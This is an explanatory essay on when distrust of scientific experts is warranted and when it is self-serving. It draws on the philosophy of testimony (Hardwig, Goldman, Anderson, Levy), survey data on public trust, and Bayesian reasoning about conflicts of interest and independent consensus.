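# Selective skepticism toward experts: when distrust of scientific authority is warranted and when it is self-serving

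## What is selective skepticism toward experts, and is being selective a fault?

Selective skepticism toward experts means doubting some experts or findings while accepting others that rest on similar evidence or methods. Someone may take antibiotics on a doctor's advice but refuse a vaccine the same doctor recommends, or accept what astronomers report about distant planets but dismiss what climate scientists report about Earth. Philosophers treat this as a question about testimony, meaning what people can learn from the word of others. Psychologists ask how far wishes and loyalties shape it, and survey researchers try to measure how common it is and which experts people doubt. Everyone chooses which experts to trust, because nobody can check more than a small part of what science has found. Calling someone's skepticism "selective", though, often implies that they trust whichever experts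 suit them, and sometimes that is fair.

### Depending on the word of others

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that a worn carburetor makes his car stall. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only after years of training.

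Hardwig argues that a layperson's belief is rational if they have good reasons to think an expert has done the necessary inquiry, even if they could never carry out that inquiry, judge its quality or understand its result. His own unsuccessful struggle with freshman calculus suggested to him that he might never be able to follow the case for relativity. He thought it absurd to require first-hand evidence for rational belief, because people would then become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

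Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then searched the pictures for the 47 events that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Less extreme cases differ only in degree. Hardwig notes that most footnotes are appeals to authority, and that scientists repeat a colleague's experiment only when it is important and something about it looks wrong.

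A layperson who checks up on an expert still depends on experts, because checking means asking other experts. Hardwig therefore concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer, and that always thinking for oneself would produce crude and untested beliefs. But he allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer on the ground that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure from others in the field. Such charges count for more from a layperson than from a colleague, because a colleague can test a biased argument on its merits, while a layperson has only the expert's word. Hardwig spends little time on this exception, but most disputes about selective skepticism are about whether it applies. The doubter claims that one of these conditions holds, and the critic replies that the doubter merely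 dislikes the answer.

### Experts, authorities and trust

Hardwig defines an expert as someone whose view comes from sustained and relevant inquiry, which makes error less likely but does not rule it out. He does not require an expert to be right, because often even the experts cannot tell who is right. The expert community consists of the people whose training and work bear on a question, together with the journals, conferences and other institutions through which they check one another.

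A scientific authority is a person or body that speaks for science in public, such as a health agency. It may report the expert community's view faithfully, simplify it, or distort it for political reasons, so people can distrust the authority without distrusting the experts. Americans seem to make a similar distinction. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) describes surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran between April 2021 and August 2026. Confidence in US health institutions has fallen since the start of President Trump's second term, while people's confidence in their own doctors and other providers has stayed high.

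Epistemic trust means accepting what someone says as true without checking it. It differs from trusting people to be kind or to spend public money well, though surveys often fail to separate these kinds of trust. Trust is calibrated when its strength matches how often the source is right on the type of question being asked. If a physician is right 95% of the time about drug doses and 60% of the time about diets, calibrated trust in that physician is strong on doses and weak on diets, and a patient who trusted the physician equally on both would be making a mistake.

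The last term is personal stake, meaning what a person gains or loses, in health, money, habits or standing, if a finding is true or if people act on it. A smoker and a tobacco company's chemist both have a stake in the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. The chemist's stake may make the chemist's testimony less reliable. The smoker's stake has no bearing on whether the testimony is sound, but it may make the smoker a worse judge of it.

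### How selective distrust is in practice

People who say they distrust science still accept nearly all of it. *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States* (Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier, 2025) reports four online studies with 782 American participants in total. Participants answered about ten science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. After each answer, they saw the answer on which scientists agree and said whether they accepted it. At the end, they answered questions about their trust in science and belief in conspiracy theories. The third and fourth studies included only people who opposed the COVID-19 vaccines, had not taken one and doubted the safety of routine childhood immunization. The fourth study also replaced textbook facts with recent findings that few people would know, such as the electric charge of the Higgs boson.

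Participants accepted the scientific answer 95.1% of the time. The rate was 87.3% among those who said they did not trust science at all, and 87.2% among those who rated it "completely true" that the Earth is flat and that scientists have covered this up. Prior knowledge does not explain the result, because participants had answered only 65.8% of the questions correctly before they saw the scientific answer. In the fourth study, participants answered 36% of the questions correctly at first, then accepted 91% of the scientific answers.

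General trust in science correlated only weakly with acceptance of the facts (0.16 to 0.30), but strongly and negatively with belief in conspiracy theories (−0.64). When the researchers asked the two vaccine-skeptical groups why they had accepted the scientific answers, more people said they had verified them independently than said they trusted scientists. These people were relying on scientists' word, though they described themselves as people who don't. It is hard to see how anyone could verify the ratio of two kinds of brain cell in the middle of an online survey, and in the fourth study, where the researchers counted, participants opened an average of 1.36 of the 20 links to sources.

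Pfänder and his colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning bent toward a conclusion that the reasoner wants. On their account, people reject a few findings that threaten something they care about, and then report low trust in science as a whole because of them. The account fits the data, but the studies could not test it against its main rival. Someone who had concluded, on whatever evidence, that vaccine research in particular is corrupt would have given the same pattern of answers. The samples were also unrepresentative, and the groups of most interest were small. Only about 33 participants, or 4.2%, had no trust in science. The studies also asked about facts that almost nobody minds accepting, even a vaccine skeptic, such as that diamonds are made of carbon. They do establish, at least for Americans like these, that people who say they distrust science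 seldom distrust scientists' word in general.

Large surveys in 2026 also found that most people have some trust in science, though fewer than in 2020. Wellcome (2026), a British charitable foundation, surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries for its Global Monitor. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* reports that in the 108 countries with results for all three rounds, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77% in 2018 to 80% in 2020, then fell to 72% in 2025. The share with little or no trust rose from 13% in 2020 to 19% in 2025. Mark Henderson of Wellcome told the launch meeting that "There isn't a crisis or a wholesale collapse". The figures support this, although a six-point rise in five years is not trivial. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 77% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence that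 scientists act in the public's best interests. *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that this was down from 87% in April 2020, but that scientists still rank above business leaders and elected officials.

Trust varies a good deal with which scientists are speaking. *Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) reports a survey of 4,262 British adults, conducted in May 2026 by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) gives the share of the public with high trust, meaning a score of at least seven out of ten, as 63% for scientists in general, 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists in government and 34% for scientists in private companies. The suspicion about employers has a stated basis, as 46% agreed that scientists will not publish results their funders dislike and only 16% disagreed. An earlier British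 study for Wellcome likewise found that outright rejection of science is rare, and that skepticism often stems from worries about political influence and financial interests.

Trust varies just as much with people's politics and income. In the UK, 84% of Green Party supporters had high trust in climate scientists, compared with 19% of supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026). In the Pew survey, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Worldwide, 39% of people living comfortably trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those struggling financially.

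These surveys measure much besides whether people believe what experts say. Pew asks about scientists acting in the public's interest. Duffy and his colleagues conclude that trust depends less on whether scientists seem expert than on whether they seem to be "on the side of people like them". Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation, interviewed for an article that Gavi carried, said of falling trust in Africa that people believe science works but question whose priorities it serves. In *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that people often object to a policy that follows from a finding rather than to the finding itself. A farmer who scores climate scientists at three out of ten may doubt what they say, thinking their temperature records false, or may think the records accurate and resent the fuel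 tax.

### Why being selective is no fault in itself

A person who wasn't selective would have to doubt all experts equally or trust them all equally. By Hardwig's argument, someone who doubted them all equally could reasonably believe very little, and hardly anyone in the American studies came close to doing so. Trusting them all equally fails when two experts disagree, and it is unjustified even when they don't, because experts differ in how often they are right. If company scientists do hold back results that their funders dislike, calibrated trust requires the public to trust them less than university scientists. Whether the gap should be as wide as the one between 34% and 63% depends on how often company scientists mislead people, which a survey of trust cannot measure.

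A critic may object that the complaint is about people who treat *similar* evidence differently. A reader who believes one drug trial and doubts another with the same design looks inconsistent. But a result's reliability depends on more than the trial's method. If the manufacturer ran one of the trials and could have withheld an unwelcome result, the reader has a reason to treat them differently. Doing so is a fault when the trials are equally reliable, as when the only difference is that one of the drugs is the reader's own.

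Selective skepticism should therefore be judged by whether people doubt a source because it is unreliable or because doubting it suits them. The reason is seldom obvious from outside, as the divide over climate scientists shows. Green and Reform supporters were rating the same scientists, so the gap of 65 percentage points must come from differences in what the two groups have heard and from whom, what they value, or what they expect climate policy to cost them. Many people on at least one side probably trust the scientists far too much or too little, but the gap doesn't show which side. People trust too much when they believe a source more than its record warrants, perhaps because it shares their politics, and too little when they discount a source that has earned belief. Psychologists disagree about which error is more common, and so about the effectiveness of epistemic vigilance, the set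 of mental mechanisms by which people check what they are told and who tells them.

### How much an expert's word should count

Probability theory makes the two errors measurable. A person's credence in a claim is how probable the person takes it to be. A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. On hearing an expert speak, the listener should revise those odds by Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is a single multiplication:

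odds after hearing the expert = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the expert's statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks a new drug has a 20% chance of working, and an independent researcher endorses 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio for an endorsement is 90/10, or 9. An endorsement therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 9, from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. Counting cases gives the same answer: of 100 such drugs, 20 work, and the researcher endorses 18 of them and 8 of the other 80, so 18 of the 26 endorsements are correct.

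If the researcher owns shares in the manufacturer, the researcher may still say "yes" to 90% of the drugs that work, but the financial interest raises the rate for useless drugs to 60%. The ratio drops to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the listener should put the chance that the drug works at about 27%. The researcher may know as much as before, but "yes" is now nearly worthless as a guide because the listener would probably have heard it even if the drug were useless.

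| | Independent expert | Expert with an interest in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when the claim is true | 90% | 90% |
| Says "yes" when the claim is false | 10% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | 9 | 1.5 |
| Credence after a "yes", starting from 20% | 69% | 27% |
| Credence after a "no", starting from 20% | 3% | 6% |

A listener who overlooks the second expert's shares will be 69% confident in that expert's answer when only 27% is warranted. If the listener instead imagines that the first expert owns shares, their confidence in that expert's "yes" will be 27% when it should be 69%. The two mistakes are the same size. A rule such as "always be skeptical" prevents the first but leads to the second, and "always trust the science" does the reverse.

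The bottom row shows that an expert with a stake in the answer can still provide useful evidence. When the shareholder admits that the drug does not work, the odds that it works fall to a quarter of what they were, because the shareholder had a reason to say the opposite. A listener who distrusts everything such experts say loses that information. There is also a limit to what distrust can justify. An expert who said "yes" equally often to good and useless drugs would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the listener at 20%. To become *less* confident on hearing "yes", the listener would have to think that the expert is more likely to say it about a useless drug than a good one. Some people take a health agency's assurance of safety as a sign of danger, and to justify this they need a much stronger premise than that the agency is biased or careless.

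Hardwig might have objected to this calculation, because he held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. He argued that the case for a claim gets no stronger when one more person learns that an expert has made it. Under Bayes' rule, however, anything that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false counts as evidence, and an expert's "yes" normally qualifies. The disagreement is mostly about the word "evidence". Hardwig partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that most of his argument needs only the point that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. The likelihood ratio reflects that dependence, since it falls toward 1 if the expert's own grounds are bad.

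The harder problem is that listeners applying the rule have to estimate the 60% themselves, from what they can see of an expert's employer, funding and past record. They have a motive to set the figure high when they dislike the expert's answer and to skip the estimate when they like it.

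## How can someone without training decide which experts to believe?

Someone without training has to judge an expert without being able to judge the science. This is hardest when two experts contradict each other, because even someone willing to defer must then choose between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-experts problem in *Experts* (2001). His novice has no opinions on the disputed subject, or none firm enough to use, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. The novice therefore can't rate experts by how well their views match the novice's own, as scientists can with colleagues.

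In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust had to be at least partly blind. Goldman disagrees, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that one expert's case is better than another's. Similarly, jurors did not see the crime, but they can learn whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman lists five comparable checks on scientists.

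### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Experts' arguments, the first item on the list, help a novice less than one might expect. Much of what an expert says in defense of a view is "esoteric", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether it is true. Outsiders also cannot tell whether it supports the conclusion. But a novice can still observe how each expert handles objections. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. Speed and fluency count for less, because coaching can produce them. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts also debate well. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that skill in argument carries much weight as a sign of expertise.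 They are probably right about a scientist facing a professional advocate, but the way people handle objections can still expose someone who has barely studied the subject.

A novice can also count how many other experts take each side. The count is informative only to the extent that those experts would have noticed if their side were wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement is no further evidence that the guru is right.

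A layperson can easily look up experts' degrees, university posts and prizes, which show how third parties have rated them. Goldman treats these credentials as another form of agreement, because an institution certifies trainees once they have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that it considers fundamental. Credentials are therefore only as reliable as the field that grants them, and Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but much less real expertise. Credentials also reflect past work, and an expert can become less reliable after earning them. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

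Interests and biases are often the easiest things for a novice to discover. If only one of two experts has a reason to lie or shade the truth, and the novice knows nothing else about them, Goldman says the novice should trust the other more. His evidence includes a review of cancer-drug studies, in which studies funded by companies reached unfavorable conclusions far less often than those funded by nonprofits. Comparing experts' interests does not help when both have something to gain. It can also miss a bias that a whole field shares, for instance if researchers habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding. Colleagues' agreement and formal credentials would then reflect the same bias, so a novice who checked them would find only more support for the exaggerated claims.

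Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's record of being right. A novice seems unable to check that record, because someone who cannot judge what an expert says today could not have judged what the same expert said ten years ago. Goldman answers that outsiders can sometimes check a statement later, even if they could not judge it when it was made. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Someone who has kept a note of the prediction can then credit the astronomer with having known something that others did not, without learning any astronomy.

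Novices can judge repairs in the same way. A driver may not know why a car won't start, but can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Such evidence is strongest where a guess would almost certainly fail, as when a doctor picks a medicine that works from among tens of thousands, or engineers land a spacecraft on the moon. If some experts have proved themselves, a novice also has grounds for trusting the people they trained or vouch for. But novices can seldom find the track records they need, and a juror cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

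### Anderson's checklist

Anderson (2011) is more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She asks how democracies can base policy on research that most voters cannot assess, and answers that voters can judge whom to believe by using four groups of criteria.

| What to judge | What a layperson can look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Degrees and their subject, current publications in the field, citations and grants, leading positions and major prizes |
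| Honesty | Funding from someone with a stake in the claim, past plagiarism or faked data, selective use of figures or quotations, misrepresentation of opponents |
| Responsibility | Avoiding peer review or refusing to share data, repeating refuted claims without answering the refutation, supporting theories that the public knows to be baseless or associating with people who do |
| Consensus | Reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, reports by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences |

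She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. A person's word counts for much more once they are active in research on the question, while a doctorate in some other science counts for little on a subject as technical as the climate. To pass her test of responsibility, a reply only has to be one that would answer the objection if it were true. Suppose someone says that no fossils show one species turning into another, and a paleontologist describes a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the first person merely repeats that there are no such fossils, a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the reply ignores the evidence. If the person had instead objected that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have passed the test, even though it is false.

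Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts largely agree, and then to accept their view despite a few dissenters. She claims that anyone with a high school education and web access can do this, using the first few results of a simple search or prominent links from them. When she tried it on global warming, the search led to Wikipedia, and from there to the main international report on the science and a survey of published papers, none of which rejected human-caused warming.

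Her claim is about what people can do. She knew that American opinion lagged behind the scientists, and she blamed irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values. But global warming was a favorable test, because the dispute was decades old and scientific bodies had already written the summaries that a layperson needs. Such summaries may not exist in the first weeks of an epidemic. The items on the list also differ greatly in difficulty. Looking up a degree takes a minute, but recognizing that someone has used figures selectively usually requires knowing something about the figures left out.

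### Fields that outsiders cannot check

A track record helps outsiders more in some fields than in others. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if the average adult can recognize its successes. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few people can follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the field and therefore the licenses it issues. A "subtle" field offers outsiders no such test. To Nguyen, a good proof in number theory looks the same as machine-made garbage. Particle physics is also subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone knows that reactors and bombs work, which gives outsiders an indirect reason to trust it.

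Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a subtle field that has no link of this kind to an obvious one. Only people who already have the expertise can recognize it in others. His likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics, and he suspects that macroeconomics may be another. On an island, honest effort can make things worse, because people whose views are slightly wrong will choose advisers who seem sensible to them, and these advisers will reinforce the mistakes. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and it can form without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Few sciences are complete islands, but some are more isolated than others.

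Even practical fields have parts that outsiders cannot check. Levy points out that drivers can tell whether their new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient who recovers after taking an antibiotic has some evidence that it worked, though the infection might have cleared up anyway. A vaccinated person who stays well has much less to go on, because many unvaccinated people stay well too, and the benefit shows only when researchers compare large groups. Someone who trusts doctors about antibiotics but doubts them about vaccines may therefore be relying on the only track record they can see. They may be badly wrong about vaccines, but the error need not come from wishful thinking.

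In other cases, experts disagree about what counts as success. Levy's example is the COVID-19 lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from the disease but also slowed the economy and isolated people. Scoring the forecasts requires knowing the total effect on health, and researchers still dispute even how the 2008 recession affected death rates. Grundmann adds that many sciences make few predictions, and that scientists test many of those predictions in laboratories, where laypeople can't interpret the results. He recommends trusting science as an institution to select competent people, and then following the view they agree on. He thinks laypeople should withdraw that trust if they learn, perhaps from journalists, that a field has stopped tolerating dissent or that fraud has corrupted it. This is sensible advice for people who already think science selects its members well, but many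 people who distrust a field doubt that it does.

Even a complete view of every expert's record would not be enough to tell someone whom to believe. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, with some error. They can all see one another's records, and they also move toward the average opinion of the colleagues whose forecasts have been best so far. In a comparison version, the scientists rank one another in the same way but learn only from their own tosses. Over 100 rounds, the scientists who listened to the top performers were less accurate on average than those who listened to nobody, and prestige was a much poorer guide to which of them were right.

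The cause is early luck. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one forecaster correctly puts the chance of heads at 60% while another puts it at 40%. The second forecaster has the better record whenever most of the tosses so far have come up tails, which has a probability of 40% after one toss, 25% after 11 and about 7% after 51. Scientists who choose early whom to follow will therefore often choose someone lucky. Once they have all moved toward the same opinion, their later records hardly differ. When Huang had the scientists wait 50 rounds before listening to anyone, their accuracy improved greatly. Making half of them choose their informants at random helped only modestly.

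Huang's simulation models scientists judging one another, and real fields do not score every forecast. But a novice who follows the most respected scientist relies on other scientists' judgments, and so has reason to ask whether that scientist's reputation comes from a long record or one early success.

### Can the criteria correct misplaced trust?

Levy accepts that people rightly use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's, but he denies that the criteria can correct someone who already trusts the wrong people. He argues that in a long-running dispute, applying any of them properly requires the expertise that the novice lacks. Judging whether scientists agree for good reasons requires knowing how far they ought to rely on one another, which varies even between branches of the same discipline. Judging whether money has corrupted research requires knowing how the money affected it. For example,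 the tobacco industry paid for studies of real but rare causes of lung cancer, and a layperson would have had trouble seeing why this was more misleading than government-funded research.

Credentials are no easier to use, because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the people who spread doubt about climate science. He would rank near the top of Anderson's ladder if we ignored that climate science was not his field. Opponents of the COVID-19 vaccines cite Robert Malone, who describes himself as the inventor of mRNA technology.

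Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts universities will believe a professor, and one who trusts a newspaper will believe the experts it quotes. Viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, and readers of *The New York Times* both respond to the short description that identifies an expert. In Levy's view, the two audiences use the same method but start out trusting different sources. He compares a novice who rules on a scientific dispute to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges a question in someone else's field. If trespassing experts are unreliable, novices should be even less reliable. Levy would therefore put less effort into teaching people criteria and more into improving the signals they receive, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

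His argument is strongest for long disputes in which someone is paying to prolong the doubt. These disputes are a biased sample, as he half admits when he says that people have usually already used any track record that is easy to read. The criteria may have settled many other questions so easily that nobody remembers a dispute. A criterion can also be useful without settling a dispute. A novice who learns that only one of two experts sells the product should treat that expert's endorsement as weaker evidence, even without knowing how much weaker.

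Some trust also rests on results that people can see without already trusting an institution, such as planes staying in the air. That is a reason to trust aeronautical engineering, but it gives little reason to trust climate science. Someone who boards planes and rejects climate science may be wrong, but the safety of planes doesn't show that.

### Doing one's own research

Because experts are hard to judge, a layperson might instead examine the evidence directly, as the slogan "do your own research" recommends. This approach has some merit. Anderson notes that laypeople often have knowledge from their own situation that bears on a scientific question, and that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgments that enter applied research. A patient, for instance, knows better than any researcher which side effects they could tolerate. Levy grants that choosing between two experts'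 answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, because the novice can build on whatever both experts accept. He also grants that outsiders are sometimes more reliable than experts, as when a field is corrupt.

Levy thinks that choosing between experts' competing answers requires much of the training that made the experts worth consulting. Grundmann observes that true theories often strike laypeople as completely counterintuitive, so finding a claim convincing is a poor sign that it is true. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2024) add that beginners are badly placed to notice what they are missing. For example, an untrained reader of a drug trial may not know to look for the patients who dropped out, as a trained reader would, and may finish the paper feeling well informed.

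Experiments on web searches support part of this worry. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which people judged whether news articles were true. Encouraging them to search online made them roughly a fifth more likely to rate a false article as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. This is a problem for Anderson's method, which relies on the first few results of a search. However, the articles were mostly recent, and reliable sources may have had little time to respond to them. Her search on global warming led to pages that many people had already corrected.

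Feeling well informed about a subject is weak evidence of having researched it well. *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (Light and colleagues, 2022) compared what people knew with what they thought they knew. Its five studies covered seven issues on which scientists largely agree, including vaccination and genetically modified food, as well as attitudes to COVID-19 measures. The people most opposed to the scientific consensus knew the least and rated their own understanding the highest. Similarly, the vaccine skeptics whom Pfänder and his colleagues studied said they had verified facts but opened few of the links. These correlations don't show whether overconfidence leads people to reject the consensus or whether people who reject it for other reasons come to think they understand the subject.

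Finding out who employs a dissenting scientist is research too, and it is much easier than reanalyzing the scientist's data. The slogan covers both, but the evidence against it applies mainly to trying to judge the claim itself, not to looking things up in general.

### Which cues people use

People respond to some of Goldman's cues without instruction. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, relevant expertise and conflict of interest, in three experiments. The participants were 105 psychology students and two groups recruited online, 110 people from various countries and 105 Australians. Each participant read 16 invented newspaper items of about 50 words each. In each item, a scientist reported a real finding, such as that northern black swifts fly higher on moonlit nights, and a critic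 called it debatable.

The researchers varied only the critic, who worked in the relevant field in half the items and in a different field in the other half. Half the critics also had an interest in opposing the finding, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills or a commitment to a rival theory. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the scientist and how much they believed the finding.

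All three groups believed the finding more when the critic came from another field, by 0.65 points among the students, 0.30 in the international group and 0.46 among the other Australians. A critic's conflict of interest raised the students' belief in the finding by 0.39 points and made no detectable difference in the other two groups. In every group, people who scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning took more account of the critic's field when they rated the scientist. Higher-scoring students also took more account of the critic's conflict of interest when they rated the scientist or the finding, but higher scorers in the other two groups did not.

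In the third experiment, participants also rated the critics' trustworthiness. They gave critics with a conflict of interest an average of 3.96, compared with 4.95 for the others, but did not believe the disputed finding any more when its critics had a conflict. This is hard to justify. If an objection counts for less because the critic profits from it, it should also reduce belief in the finding less. This may partly be because participants sometimes missed the conflict. They correctly judged whether there was one in about 12 of the 16 items, where guessing would have given 8, and did better on expertise, with about 14.

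The effects are small, and the cue was only a few words about the critic's job. Every item included a critic, so the experiments cannot show how much a dispute in itself lowers belief in a finding. The researchers also chose neutral topics, such as how high swifts fly, which few participants probably cared about. Still, the third experiment is an exception to Levy's view that people mostly apply the criteria as well as anyone could expect. Its Australian participants noticed many of the conflicts of interest but did not take them into account when judging the finding.

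## When is agreement among scientists good evidence?

A layperson who can't tell which of two experts is right can ask what the rest of the field thinks. Anderson recommends this, and people do it whenever they cite the scientific consensus on climate or vaccines. But scientists may agree because each independently found the same thing, or because they all trusted the same colleague. Agreement is much stronger evidence in the first case, though the two can look alike to an outsider.

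### Independent and copied opinions

Suppose a listener gives a claim odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. An expert's endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 10, or about 23%. If four more experts of the same quality independently reach the same answer, the combined likelihood ratio is 3⁵, or 243, which raises the original odds to 243 to 10, or about 96%. If the four have only repeated the first expert, they add no evidence, and the listener should stay at 23%.

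Independent experts may still agree often, because people who are good at finding the truth will tend to find the same truth. What matters is whether they would also make the same mistakes. Goldman uses a formula for two concurring opinions that comes to this:

ratio for both experts = ratio for the first × (chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong)

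A guru's blind follower always agrees, whether the guru is right or wrong, so the part in brackets is 1 ÷ 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time in either case, so occasional disagreement doesn't prove independent thought. Goldman describes two ways a second scientist can do better. The scientist can run a separate experiment, or can check the first scientist's reasons for missed objections and agree only if the reasons survive. The middle row of the table shows the case where four colleagues each make a modest check of this second kind.

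| What the other four experts do | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the question independently | 243 | 96% |
| Check the first expert's reasons, agreeing 60% of the time if the expert is right and 40% if wrong | 15.2 | 60% |
| Repeat the first expert | 3 | 23% |

By the same arithmetic, two independent dissenters outweigh five experts who all rely on one person, 9 to 3. Goldman therefore does not let a simple majority decide. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a novice to believe the creationists, because he thinks they depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

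Goldman also argues more broadly that if a listener knows several people's opinions depend wholly on one another, no more than one of those opinions should move the listener. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not true in general, because a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount Coady's example of sensible people who believe a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record, though they may be bad at forecasting themselves. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, finds the argument persuasive and describes how it applies to climate science. Even if most climate scientists had relied on a few colleagues, they would have been well placed to pick the right ones.

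Coady is right that followers can add evidence, but they add much less than people who looked for themselves. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be skilled, with a likelihood ratio of 3, or to be guessing at random. A skilled forecaster predicts cold before 75% of cold days and 25% of other days, and a guesser predicts it before half of each. Someone who can't tell which kind the forecaster is should average these rates to 62.5% and 37.5%, which gives a forecast of cold a ratio of about 1.7. If a neighbor who follows only skilled forecasters believes the forecast, the ratio rises to 3. The neighbor has added evidence without knowing anything about the weather, so Goldman's principle is too strong. His formula still holds, because such a neighbor is more likely to agree when the forecaster is right. But a hundred such neighbors could not raise the ratio above 3, because their agreement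 shows only that the forecaster is skilled.

Barnett reaches a compatible answer in *Belief Dependence* by asking whether the listener could have predicted the agreement. If knowing the first opinion makes the second certain, the second adds no evidence. This test also detects dependence between people who haven't copied each other. Barnett imagines a chicken walking past. One woman judges from its head movements that it is female, while millions of people judge from its strut that it is male. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. An onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all use the same method, and if it is wrong about this chicken, they are all wrong. Likewise, a hundred papers that use the same flawed instrument may provide little more evidence than one.

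### What a trustworthy consensus looks like

Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a consensus deserves belief when the scientists' knowledge explains it better than luck, shared bias or a wish to present a united front. Miller proposes three conditions, which a community can meet to varying degrees.

Agreement among scientists is good evidence only if they share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their words. Delegates to the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo agreed on a text that used terms such as "women's empowerment" loosely enough for each side to interpret them in its own way. Physicists, by contrast, disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, but they use the same mathematics, so their agreement on the theory's predictions is real.

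Miller also requires that different lines of evidence appear to support the same conclusion and that no contrary evidence be ignored. If epidemiologists who count cases and toxicologists who test animals both conclude that a chemical is harmful, a flaw in either method is unlikely to explain the agreement. Miller thinks this improves on Goldman's approach because scientists who divide up the work and criticize one another often do better than those who work in isolation.

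The third condition is social diversity. Miller wants the scientists who agree to have different employers, financial ties and backgrounds, partly to guard against biases that nobody has thought of. Suppose studies of several kinds all found that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies had paid for every one. The evidence would be varied, but the funding would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

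In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes also bases trust on open criticism within a diverse community, whose members are more likely to notice one another's assumptions. Jack Wright distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. Both make a mistaken consensus less likely by giving a group more critical viewpoints. Wright rejects a purported mathematical proof that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable, so the benefit of autonomy seems to depend on the criticism it makes possible.

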